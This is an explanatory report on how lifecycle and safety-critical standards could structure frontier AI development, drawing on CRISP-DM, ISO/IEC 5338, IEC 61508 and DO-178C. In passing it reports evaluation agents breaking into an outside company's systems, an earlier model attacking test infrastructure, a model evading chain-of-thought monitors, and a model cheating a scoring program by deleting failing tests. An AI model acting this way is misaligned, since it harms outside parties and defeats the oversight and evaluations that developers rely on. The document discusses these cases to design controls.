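# Lifecycle risk-management standards for frontier AI development and how they are structured

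## What a lifecycle standard is and how frontier models are made

A lifecycle risk-management standard is a document that divides the making of an AI model into phases, such as data preparation and training, and sets out what the developer must do, produce and control in each. Each phase contains tasks, and each task produces an output, which can be a document, a dataset, a trained model or a decision. Engineers have long used such standards to build aircraft, railway signalling and medical devices. Their use for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, is recent and unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and address narrow systems.

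OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, includes a small example of such a phase. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". The phase is internal deployment, meaning use of the model inside the company that built it. The task is to test the model's alignment, which here means roughly whether it keeps to the limits its developer has set. The output is the test result, and the control is a rule that staff may not start using the model until it passes. OpenAI adopted this step as its own practice. A lifecycle standard would require it of every developer that follows the standard, and would probably add who must sign the result and how long the company must keep it.

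### How developers make a frontier model

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into six stages: data collection and curation, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and post-deployment monitoring and updates. It has no separate stage for planning or evaluation, though both matter to a lifecycle standard. Planning comes first because a developer has to commit computing power, data and specialised staff before it has a model to examine, and the report puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

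Data collection is a large operation. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The data came from the public web, partners, users of products such as ChatGPT (subject to their privacy settings), and professionals who produced samples of real office work. Some was synthetic, meaning it was generated by other AI models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI filtered the data for quality, duplicates, personal information and illegal content.

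In pre-training, the developer runs this material through a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

Post-training prepares the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between these techniques and testing until they are satisfied with the results. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra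 is the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training.

Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. If a standard placed its main risk assessment at the end of pre-training, developers would therefore assess a model before it gained much of its ability.

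The developer then integrates the model with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Some of the added software, called scaffolding, lets a model plan and act over many steps, so integration can make the model more capable as well as usable. Deployment may be internal or external, and external release often happens in stages. OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers within days. Developers continue to update models after release, usually through further fine-tuning, which avoids a new pre-training run.

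Developers evaluate models throughout this process. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "iterative model evaluations" as part of the release decision process. Evaluation can also cause harm directly. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer.

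The phases overlapped in Astra's development, with data collection, training, evaluation and preparation for launch all under way within the same month. The newest data in Astra's training set dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before release. On 28 August, six days before release, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run, one of those it had held back for future versions of Astra.

Astra learned partly from the output of its predecessors, and developers can also use evidence about one model to assess another. Anthropic (2026) covers three models released in September and October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was below its higher risk thresholds largely because the more capable Opus 5.5 was. For Haiku 5.5, its small model, it ran only automated tests on chemical and biological weapons and left out trials with human experts,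 reasoning that the model is not at the frontier. This approach is sensible as long as the model ranked as more capable is also better at the specific ability being assessed. Haiku 5.5 did beat Opus 5 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions.

### Four kinds of document

Several families of document bear on this work, and they differ in what they fix.

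- Process models describe the tasks of a project, and usually their order, and leave methods and tools to the user; CRISP-DM, from data mining, is one.
- Management and risk standards set up a routine for finding, judging and reducing risk across an organisation, as ISO 31000 does for risks of every sort.
- Prescriptive safety standards name the methods, tests or controls that a developer must apply, often with heavier demands at higher levels of risk.
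- Frontier safety frameworks are developers' published policies on severe risks, and codes and laws such as the EU Code of Practice build on them.

The last family is growing quickly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of the practice into law. One example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. That rating required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

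### Hazard, harm, risk and control

These families do not share a vocabulary. The definitions here come from *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for the committees that draft safety standards.

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, though Guide 51 does not require multiplying the two. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

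The Hugging Face incident fits this scheme well. The hazard was a set of agents able to find and exploit flaws in software. The exposure was their access to computers outside the test. The hazardous event was the break-in, and the harm depended partly on how quickly someone noticed and stopped it. A developer can intervene at each element by isolating the test environment, training the model to stay within its task, or monitoring the model and cutting it off.

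Such interventions are called controls. Guide 51 uses the term "risk reduction measure", which covers supervision, training and the organisation of work as well as physical devices. It ranks inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. OpenAI similarly treats alignment as the primary defence and monitoring as a second layer.

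Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether the amount is acceptable. That amount is hard to estimate, as OpenAI's tests of Astra show. OpenAI built some of them from the hardest tasks of the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its production safeguards, tried to attack surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better able to control its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. So one control had become stronger while monitoring had become weaker, and neither result measures the probability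 of harm in ordinary use.

Other standards define risk more broadly. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones and would cover a late product launch. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for frontier AI because it focuses on harm. Guide 51 is somewhat narrow, though, since damage to an election, for example, is hard to describe as damage to health, property or the environment.

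### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether developers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system serves its intended use. A system can pass either check and fail the other. Software Improvement Group's *ISO 5338 get to know the global standard on AI systems* describes the two as meeting technical requirements and meeting expectations for intended use.

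Suppose a specification required a model to refuse 90% of disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra would pass verification. Validation would have to establish whether the safeguards stop real attackers, who can make requests that aren't in the test set, and whether honest users can still do their work. OpenAI expects the safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate tasks at first, including defensive security work, and the refusal rate doesn't measure this.

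Machine learning makes both verification and validation harder. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the final draft of standard 5338, extends older engineering processes to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2023) published the finished text that December. The draft justifies the extension on the grounds that a model learns its behaviour from data instead of following written instructions, its decisions are probabilistic, and its requirements often change as people try it out. Formal tests of correctness can therefore offer only limited guarantees. The draft keeps verification and validation as separate processes and adds a third, continuous validation, because conditions can drift from those the developer trained for, and a model that served its purpose at release may stop doing so.

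Frontier models bring two further difficulties. They have no single intended use to validate against, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list the ways people might misuse their systems. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so passing a test is weaker evidence than it once was.

### Fixing the order and fixing the methods

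People may call a standard strict for two unrelated reasons. It may set the order of work, requiring one task to finish before another begins, or it may set the methods, requiring the developer to use a named test, technique or control. The table gives four invented rules, all aimed at the risk that a model's agents break into outside systems.

| | Methods left open | Methods fixed |
|---|---|---|
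| Order left open | Keep the risk below a stated level by any means | Monitor every action of every agent, in whatever phase |
| Order fixed | Evaluate the model before internal use, with tests of your own design | Before internal use, run a named test and reach a stated score |

OpenAI's blocking evaluation belongs in the lower left cell. The company's monitoring of everything its models do internally belongs in the upper right.

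ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), usually known as 15288, is the general standard for system life cycles. It prescribes no life cycle model, method or technique. It allows organisations to run its processes repeatedly and at the same time, and it notes that stages often overlap. It still sets requirements that an organisation can fail to meet. An organisation may claim full conformance either by achieving the outcomes that 15288 lists or by carrying out its tasks, and the outcome route leaves more freedom over how to do the work.

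Rules about the order of development phases are awkward to apply when the phases overlap. A rule that data collection must end before training starts would fit poorly with a model whose newest data is four weeks old at launch. Rules tied to an event, such as "before anyone uses the model internally" or "before the training run restarts", work better because a developer can recognise the event even when the phases around it overlap. OpenAI's August restart worked this way, with the large run held until new safety and security requirements were in place.

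How specifically a standard can prescribe methods depends largely on who understands the hazards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 distinguishes standards whose drafting committee has assessed specific, known hazards from standards that leave the assessment to the manufacturer. A committee that knows the hazards can specify remedies, but the hazards of frontier models change between releases, and so do the tests worth running. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test problems had leaked into the training data, so it built a replacement from 20 newer flaws. A standard that had named ExploitBench would now require a test that every stronger model can be expected to pass. Leaving the choice of test open avoids this problem, but it also lets developers choose how their own models are tested.

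## How process models specify phases, tasks and outputs

The best-known process model is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which specifies tasks and outputs but does not prescribe methods. Data mining means searching large sets of records for useful patterns, such as signs that a customer is about to leave. Data mining is much simpler than building a frontier model, so the format of a process model is easier to see in CRISP-DM. Later work on machine learning extends CRISP-DM.

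DaimlerChrysler, SPSS, NCR and OHRA wrote CRISP-DM. DaimlerChrysler mined its own business data, SPSS and NCR sold data mining software and services, and OHRA was a Dutch insurer. Work began in 1996, and the European Commission paid part of the cost. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) set out the first full version after trials at Mercedes-Benz and OHRA.

### The phases, tasks and outputs of CRISP-DM

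CRISP-DM divides a project into six phases, which contain 24 tasks between them.

| Phase | What the team does | Some of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | Finds out what the client wants and turns it into a technical goal | Business success criteria; risks and contingencies; project plan |
| Data understanding | Collects, describes and explores the first data | Data quality report |
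| Data preparation | Selects, cleans, constructs, merges and formats the data | Final dataset; reasons for including or excluding data |
| Modelling | Chooses a technique, designs a test, then builds and assesses models | Test design; parameter settings; models |
| Evaluation | Compares the results with the business aims and reviews the work | Approved models; decision on what to do next |
| Deployment | Puts the results to use and plans their upkeep | Deployment plan; monitoring and maintenance plan; final report |

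Chapman and colleagues call the 24 tasks generic because they should apply to any data mining project, including one that uses techniques not yet invented. Generic tasks are the second of four levels, below the phases. Cleaning the data, for example, is a generic task in the data preparation phase. At the third level, a specialised task describes how to carry out a generic task in a particular setting, such as cleaning numeric values. The fourth level is the process instance, a record of what one team did, decided and found.

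In *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects*, Rajasekaran, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues (2026) describe a process instance from a foundry that casts parts for heavy vehicles. They wanted to predict defects from the behaviour of two machines that make the sand cores for the castings. Their records covered 571,673 products. Five types of defect accounted for 88% of the recorded deviations, so they limited the project to those five. They then had to trace each defective casting back to its cores, which took several rounds because the production system did not explicitly record all the links between parts.

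The outputs of one phase become the inputs of another. In the first phase, the team writes down its business success criteria, such as a 10% better response to a mailing. If a criterion is subjective, the team records who will judge it. In the modelling phase, the team writes a test design before building any models, and typically sets some data aside for testing. It then ranks the models in the task "assess model", mainly on technical grounds such as accuracy, and checks them against the business criteria in "evaluate results", a task in the next phase. The two tasks correspond roughly to verification and validation.

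CRISP-DM's evaluation phase ends with a written decision to deploy, do another round of work or set up a new project. This is close to a decision gate, where work may not continue until it meets stated conditions and someone with authority has approved it. But CRISP-DM leaves the decision to the project team as a whole and gives no named person the power to refuse.

Teams may return to earlier phases at almost any point. For example, a modelling technique may need the data in a different form, which sends the team back to data preparation. Chapman and colleagues chart only the most common returns, since a full map would be too complex to use. *CRISP-DM* (Wirth and Hipp, 2000) describes using the process model at DaimlerChrysler to predict who would respond to mailed car advertisements. Wirth and Hipp found that no phase is ever complete when the next begins, and that the only real constraint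 is that a phase cannot start before the previous one has started. The overlapping phases in GPT-6 Astra's development would easily satisfy this rule.

Wirth and Hipp advise teams to plan for three rounds, with the second taking half as long as the first and the third a quarter. A project with an eight-week first round would need 14 weeks in all. The advice comes from their own experience. The CRISP-DM documents state in several places that the phases are not strictly sequential, but Wirth and Hipp's managers got the opposite impression from the tidy diagram. The managers set tight deadlines, which led to worse solutions.

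Under CRISP-DM, teams also list risks to the project, such as a department that lacks funding, poor data, or a competitor that gets results first. CRISP-DM has very little on risk in Guide 51's sense, which concerns harm, though it includes checks for legal and ethical constraints and for permission to use the data.

### Why CRISP-DM is neutral on tools

The consortium wanted CRISP-DM to be neutral on industry, tool and application, partly because a process that names no technique does not go out of date when techniques change. This approach has held up well. The 2000 guide's examples include C4.5 decision trees and neural networks trained by back propagation. Rajasekaran and colleagues used random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, and still followed the same six phases.

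Another reason was commercial, since a shared process makes it easier for customers to compare offers from rival suppliers, and a process tied to one supplier's software would not have done this. Wirth and Hipp also worried that early customers whose projects failed would blame data mining rather than their own use of it. They thought the most important benefit for the market was that a common model would "create the impression that data mining is an established engineering practice", though a process model can give customers that impression whether or not it improves the work.

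The generic model is neutral, but people often work from versions adapted to a particular tool or sector. When Wirth and Hipp tried to hand the work over to marketing staff with little technical skill, the generic model was too abstract for the staff to use. The project team therefore wrote a specialised version for one job and one tool, Clementine, which SPSS sold. They deleted irrelevant tasks, split abstract tasks into concrete ones, and added checklists and templates. Others have adapted the model for whole sectors. Plotnikova's doctoral thesis lists adaptations for healthcare, education and logistics, and develops one for financial services.

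Even the specialised version did not specify when a task was complete. Wirth and Hipp needed completion criteria because they had hired outside contractors and had to give them deadlines. They concluded that no generic model could provide these criteria, and they had not found a satisfactory set for their own project either.

A team can also complete every task and still test its model badly. Almost all the cores in the foundry's data were free of defects, so Rajasekaran and colleagues discarded most of the good ones to leave equal numbers of good and defective cores. By their description, they then split this balanced dataset into training and test data. Defective cores were therefore far more common in the test data than in the foundry, and false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the model's warnings in real use than they did in the test. The team had the test design that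 CRISP-DM calls for, but CRISP-DM does not require the test data to match the proportions found in practice.

### Whether people use process models, and whether they help

Surveys give very different figures for the use of process models, partly because their questions differ. In some, respondents name the method they use most. CRISP-DM came first in every such poll that the website KDnuggets ran between 2002 and 2014, with 43% in the last one. The project management website Data Science PM later polled 109 people, and nearly half named CRISP-DM, but the site warns that its visitors probably care more about method than most data scientists do.

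The figures are lower in surveys of whether people follow any method at all. Saltz, Hotz and colleagues found in 2018 that 82% of the data scientists they surveyed followed no explicit process. Martinez, Viles and Olaizola surveyed 237 professionals through LinkedIn for *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022). Only 25% said they usually followed a methodology, and another 29% said it depended on the project. Asked to pick the methods they knew or had used from a list, only a quarter picked CRISP-DM, while 65% picked the Agile DS Lifecycle. None of these samples was random, so the true level of use is uncertain.

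There is less evidence on whether process models improve results. In the 2018 survey, 85% of respondents thought a better process would help, but that is an opinion about projects they had not run. Martinez and colleagues found that people who follow a methodology attach more importance to a project's risks, version control, deployment, and data security and privacy. The methodology may have taught them this, or careful people may be more likely to adopt one. Their survey did not compare project results. Martinez and colleagues also cite an estimate that 87% of data science projects never reach production, and name the lack of a defined process as one of the main causes. The estimate does not separate projects with a defined process from those without one, so it cannot support that explanation.

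Saltz, Shamshurin and Crowston ran a more direct test in *Comparing Data Science Project Management Methodologies via a Controlled Experiment* (2017). They put 85 master's students into 16 teams, with four teams using each of four methods, and gave each team 12 weeks to analyse a large set of customer surveys based on data from a real hotel chain. They judged the teams by an expert panel's view of their work, the members' satisfaction, and the members' willingness to work together again. The best method was Kanban, in which a team displays its tasks on a board and limits how many are in progress at once. The worst was Scrum, in which a team commits to a fixed set of goals for each short period, here two weeks.

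The Kanban teams worked through phases based partly on CRISP-DM, so the result is mildly encouraging for process models. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the phases from that of the limit on simultaneous tasks. Each method also had only four teams, all from one class, so differences between the classes could have affected the outcome.

The same difficulty arises outside the classroom, because teams often combine CRISP-DM with a method for organising teamwork. *Leveraging XP and CRISP-DM for Agile Data Science Projects* (2025) describes one such combination in a real organisation. It criticises CRISP-DM on its own as unpredictable and lacking agile practices, the short cycles and frequent adjustment that many software teams favour.

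Wirth and Hipp offer the most detailed account from practice, but they had an interest in the outcome because DaimlerChrysler belonged to the consortium. They admit the claims about speed and cost are hard to evaluate, and they suspect a small, single project gains less than people expected. They saw the clearest benefits in communication and in large or repeated projects. When they skipped planning and documentation to save time, they probably lost more time than they saved.

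These studies all concern the success of ordinary data projects. None measured whether a process model made the finished product less harmful, and none examined frontier model development.

### CRISP-ML(Q) and its quality loop

Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, adapted CRISP-DM to machine learning. Several of them worked at Mercedes-Benz, part of the group that had helped write CRISP-DM. They saw two gaps in it. It did not cover models that keep making decisions long after deployment, and it gave no guidance on quality assurance, the Q in the new name.

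CRISP-ML(Q) has six phases, like CRISP-DM. It merges business understanding and data understanding into one phase, because a company's data limits which objectives are realistic, and teams often change their objectives after looking at the data. It also adds a final phase for monitoring and maintenance, whereas CRISP-DM includes only a plan for this work.

The new phase is necessary because a model's performance can decline even if nobody changes it. Customers may change their habits, sensors may wear out, or a software update may change the units of a signal, so that the model misinterprets the new values. The team therefore compares incoming data with the training data and decides whether to retrain. An updated model has to pass evaluation again before deployment. Studer and colleagues also warn that a model can influence its own future training data, and recommend limiting its actions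 where this could make the system unstable.

The main addition is a quality loop, which the team applies to each task:

1. Set the requirements and constraints for the task.
2. Identify the risks that could stop the task from meeting them.
3. Choose a method that reduces any risk that is too high.
4. Check the result, and repeat the loop if the risk is still too high.

In the evaluation phase, for instance, one requirement is that the measured performance should hold on new data. Information from the test data can leak into training and make the model look better than it is. To reduce this risk, Studer and colleagues recommend holding back an extra test set, using it only for the final evaluation and never sending it to a partner. They also suggest having different teams collect the training and test data. Separate test data does not remove every problem, however. They describe an image classifier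 that did remarkably well in tests because it recognised horses by a copyright tag on the pictures. A team can catch this kind of error by examining which parts of an image the model relies on.

Studer and colleagues use a factory quality check to illustrate how a team sets requirements. Manual inspection has a failure rate of 3%, and the company wants machine learning to do better, so the business criterion is a failure rate below 3%. The team translates this into a technical criterion, an accuracy above 97%, and then adds an economic criterion, such as the money saved per part.

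The translation is simple if the failure rate is the share of parts that the inspectors misjudge. The model must then make fewer than 300 errors in 10,000 parts. But accuracy weighs missed faults and false alarms equally. If 200 of the 10,000 parts are faulty, a model that passes every part makes 200 errors, so it is 98% accurate and meets the criterion without finding a single fault. Studer and colleagues note that data scientists might also optimise the true-positive rate, which here is the share of faulty parts the model catches. The minimum criterion doesn't require this, so someone who knows the factory has to notice the problem.

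Studer and colleagues state that their process is "not designed for safety-critical systems", whose failure can injure or kill people. Such systems may need different or additional processes. Their loop addresses risks to the efficiency and success of the application. A model that does its job well but also helps someone commit a crime can pass every check in the loop, unless the team has made preventing that crime a requirement.

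The paper bases the process on industry experience and published research, and does not compare projects that used the loop with projects that did not.

### ISO/IEC 5338

ISO/IEC 5338 starts from engineering standards instead of data mining. It extends ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 and its software counterpart, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207. It is only 39 pages long because it can refer to these two standards for much of its content.

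The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) sorts processes into three types. Generic processes are identical to those in the older standards. Modified processes add, remove or change some elements and come with guidance on what is particular to AI. AI-specific processes have no direct basis in the older standards. The draft lists 33 processes, three of which have no counterpart in 15288: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation.

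These processes differ from phases because an organisation may run many of them throughout a project. Risk management is one example, listed alongside project planning, quality assurance and configuration management, which keeps track of the versions in use. The list also extends well beyond a single project to include staffing, the disposal of a system at the end of its life, and acquisition, which would apply to a developer that buys training data.

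One reason the draft gives for treating AI separately is that AI systems can make decisions that people used to make. It calls for more attention to safety, security and fairness in systems that can do more harm, but does not specify how much more. It refers readers to other ISO/IEC documents for safety-critical systems and AI risk management.

A claim of conformity to 5338, of the kind 15288 allows, could show that a developer had a risk management process, had validated its model and had continued to check it in use. An outsider would learn that somebody was responsible for this work and which records to ask for. The claim could not show that the model was safe, because 5338 describes processes and sets no maximum level of risk. Two developers could both conform and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

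### A frontier task in the same format

The format can also describe work that its designers never considered. In reinforcement learning, frontier developers often train a model in environments, which are simulated settings where the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. An environment might be a virtual computer with broken software to repair. The following illustrative entry for approving such an environment follows the CRISP-ML(Q) loop and does not describe any company's procedure.

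| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phase and task | Post-training: approve an environment before a training run uses it |
| Input | The environment's code, tasks and scoring program; a list of its tools and network connections; the version of the model that will train in it |
| Requirements | The model earns a reward only by doing the task as intended, and cannot reach computers outside the environment |
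| Risks | The model finds a way to score without doing the task, or gets out through a connection that nobody listed |
| Methods | Keep the scoring program out of the model's reach; block outside connections by default |
| Check | Run a current model through 500 attempts and review every one that scores; have a security engineer try to get out |
| Repeat | Fix any fault and run the check again; do the same if the environment or the model changes |
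| Output | A signed approval with the version, the test results and any known faults, or a refusal with reasons |

The format works quite well here because it ties the check to the start of a training run and covers two risks that require different expertise, since the people who design rewards may know little about network security. If someone later discovers a fault in the environment, the developer can look up who approved the environment and on what evidence.

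How many attempts to review is a matter of judgement that depends on the length of the training run and how much harm the cheating could do. Suppose the reviewers find no cheating in 500 attempts. If the model cheated in 0.6% of attempts, they would still get this result about one time in 20. At that rate, the model would be rewarded for cheating about 6,000 times over a training run of a million attempts, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common.

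The instruction to repeat the check when the model changes is also hard to apply, because a model in training changes all the time. A model that can't trick the scoring program on the first day may be able to a week later, so someone has to decide how often to repeat the check.

The words "as intended" also need interpretation. If the task is to repair software until it passes a set of tests, a model that deletes the failing tests has clearly not done the task as intended. But careful reviewers could disagree about a model whose code works only for the tested cases.

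The form also covers only one environment at a time, while a model may train in many. Each environment could pass its check even if the combination taught the model something nobody wanted. The developer would have to look for this by evaluating the model itself.

Finally, the form requires a signature but doesn't specify who must sign. The head of the training team could sign it, although that person may be under pressure to start the run on time. Standards for safety-critical software, such as DO-178C for aircraft, settle more of these points in advance by basing the required checks on how severe a failure could be.

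## How safety-critical standards prescribe methods

Like DO-178C, IEC 61508 (for industrial equipment) and ISO 26262 (for road vehicles) have the developer assign a level to the system or function. The level determines which methods the developer must use, how thoroughly to apply them, and often who must check the work.

### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published it in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. According to Lundteigen's textbook chapter *Functional Safety* (2026), a company applying the standard analyses the hazards of its equipment before adding any safety system. If the risk is higher than the company will accept, it adds safety functions and gives each one a safety integrity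 level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much the function has to reduce the risk.

Each level has a numerical target. If a function has to act less than once a year on average, the target is its probability of failing when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, the target is its number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
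|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A continuously running SIL 4 function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers regard anything better than the SIL 4 range as unrealistic, so a company whose analysis calls for it has to redesign the equipment. Some industries exclude even SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

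Engineers can estimate how often hardware will wear out, but it is harder to estimate how often a design error will cause a failure. The error is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. IEC 61508 addresses these systematic faults by prescribing how people work. Its software part sets lifecycle phases and activities that "shall be applied" during design and development (IEC, 2010).

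Tables in the standard grade each technique by level. A developer must use a mandatory technique. It may leave out a highly recommended one if it explains why, and it may replace a recommended one with something equally capable without giving a reason. The hardware tables also set how effective the technique has to be. These four entries come from Lundteigen's adaptation:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
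|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document each development step | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, medium | Mandatory, high |
| Build from small modules with clear interfaces | Highly recommended, low | Highly recommended, low | Highly recommended, medium | Highly recommended, high |
| Specify the design mathematically (formal methods) | No recommendation | Recommended, low | Recommended, medium | Recommended, high |
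| Check error-prone code systematically or by computer | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

IEC 61508 is less rigid than its reputation suggests. The table that includes formal methods lists six options, and the developer must choose at least one. Even at SIL 4, the developer could choose checklists or simulation instead of formal methods.

Manufacturers can build the rules into their tools. For example, the engineering software for one of ABB's safety controllers checks programs against a list of rules that depends on the SIL. Breaking some rules produces a warning, and breaking others stops the engineer from loading the program.

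The standard divides the work into 16 phases, from concept to decommissioning. After a change, the team must return to whichever earlier phase the change affects, so it may have to revisit the hazard analysis if a pressure limit changes. IEC 61511, the version for the process industry, also requires an independent review before start-up.

### ISO 26262 and DO-178C

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. The manufacturer rates each hazardous event by how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. These three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. Level D applies only when all three ratings are at their worst, as they might be if the steering locked at motorway speed. If any one rating is a step better, the level is C. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management.

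ISO 26262 then recommends techniques by level in tables, as IEC 61508 does. One technique, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a car may release its parking brake only if the driver is pressing the pedal and the doors are shut. The tester needs one case in which both conditions hold, one in which only the pedal condition fails, and one in which only the door condition fails. ISO 26262 recommends this technique at levels A to C and highly recommends it at level D.

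DO-178C, published in 2011, requires the same technique for the most critical aircraft software. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the author must verify the work, which partly determines who may sign. DO-178C mostly sets objectives and lets the developer propose how to meet them, so it prescribes fewer named techniques than IEC 61508.

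Most distinctively, it requires the developer to trace requirements to source code and back. The developer links each system requirement to high-level software requirements, those to more detailed requirements, and the detailed requirements to source code. Following the links forward can reveal requirements that nobody implemented, and following them backward can reveal code that no requirement called for, which might do something unexpected in flight.

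The developer writes tests from the requirements and then measures which parts of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. The method works only if people can state what the software should do and can read the code that does it.

### Why testing is not enough

These standards prescribe so much of the process because testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. If a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e⁻ʳⁿ, which is 5% when rn is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n hours can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

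By the same rule, 500 clean attempts in a training environment could not rule out cheating in 0.6% of attempts, since 3 divided by 500 is 0.006. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, the upper limit for SIL 4, the tester needs 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. Even the weakest SIL 1 target would require 34 years of testing on one machine.

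Running 10,000 copies at once would take about three and a half years, but the conditions have to match real use, and nobody may change the software in the meantime. Lundteigen notes that upgrades can make earlier field data invalid.

IEC 61508 gives some credit for operating experience. BSI's *BS IEC 61508 7 2000* (2000), the British edition of its seventh part, includes a table of the operating history needed for each integrity level. For devices, the certification company Exida suggests 30 million hours of use across at least ten applications. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is ten times the limit for SIL 4.

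Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993, when aircraft makers were giving software more control over flight, that testing alone cannot show that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. The standards therefore add an indirect argument that few design errors should remain if the developers used methods that prevent and expose them.

The weak point in this argument is the link between the methods and the failure rate. Committees of experts decided which techniques suit which level, and nobody can test whether a SIL 4 process achieves 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, because the test would take the same 300 million hours.

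### Evidence that the standards reduce failures

It is easier to study whether the standards help at all, but there is still little evidence. A fair test would compare similar systems built with and without a standard, but companies have little reason to build both. Most of the evidence comes from studies of past accidents or finished code.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, examined 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 44% of them mainly to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 21% to changes made after the system entered service. The rest arose in installation, operation and maintenance. These figures support covering the whole lifecycle, since better programming alone would have prevented few of the incidents. They do not show that following a standard would have prevented the others, because the study had no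 comparison group of companies that followed one.

Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence company, reported in 2003 on reviews of military aircraft software. Analysts had examined the code without running it, after the suppliers had finished their own checks. About 1% of the anomalies they found had implications for safety. They found no clear difference between code written to level A and code written to level B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, even though level A requires more testing.

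That result casts some doubt on the value of the extra work at level A. It is weaker evidence about the standard as a whole, because both groups of code had followed it. Anomalies in code are also only a rough guide to failures in flight.

Airliners have an excellent safety record, and very few accidents have involved programming errors. Pilot training, maintenance, better engines and accident investigation also made flying safer, so it is hard to say how much of the record is due to DO-178C.

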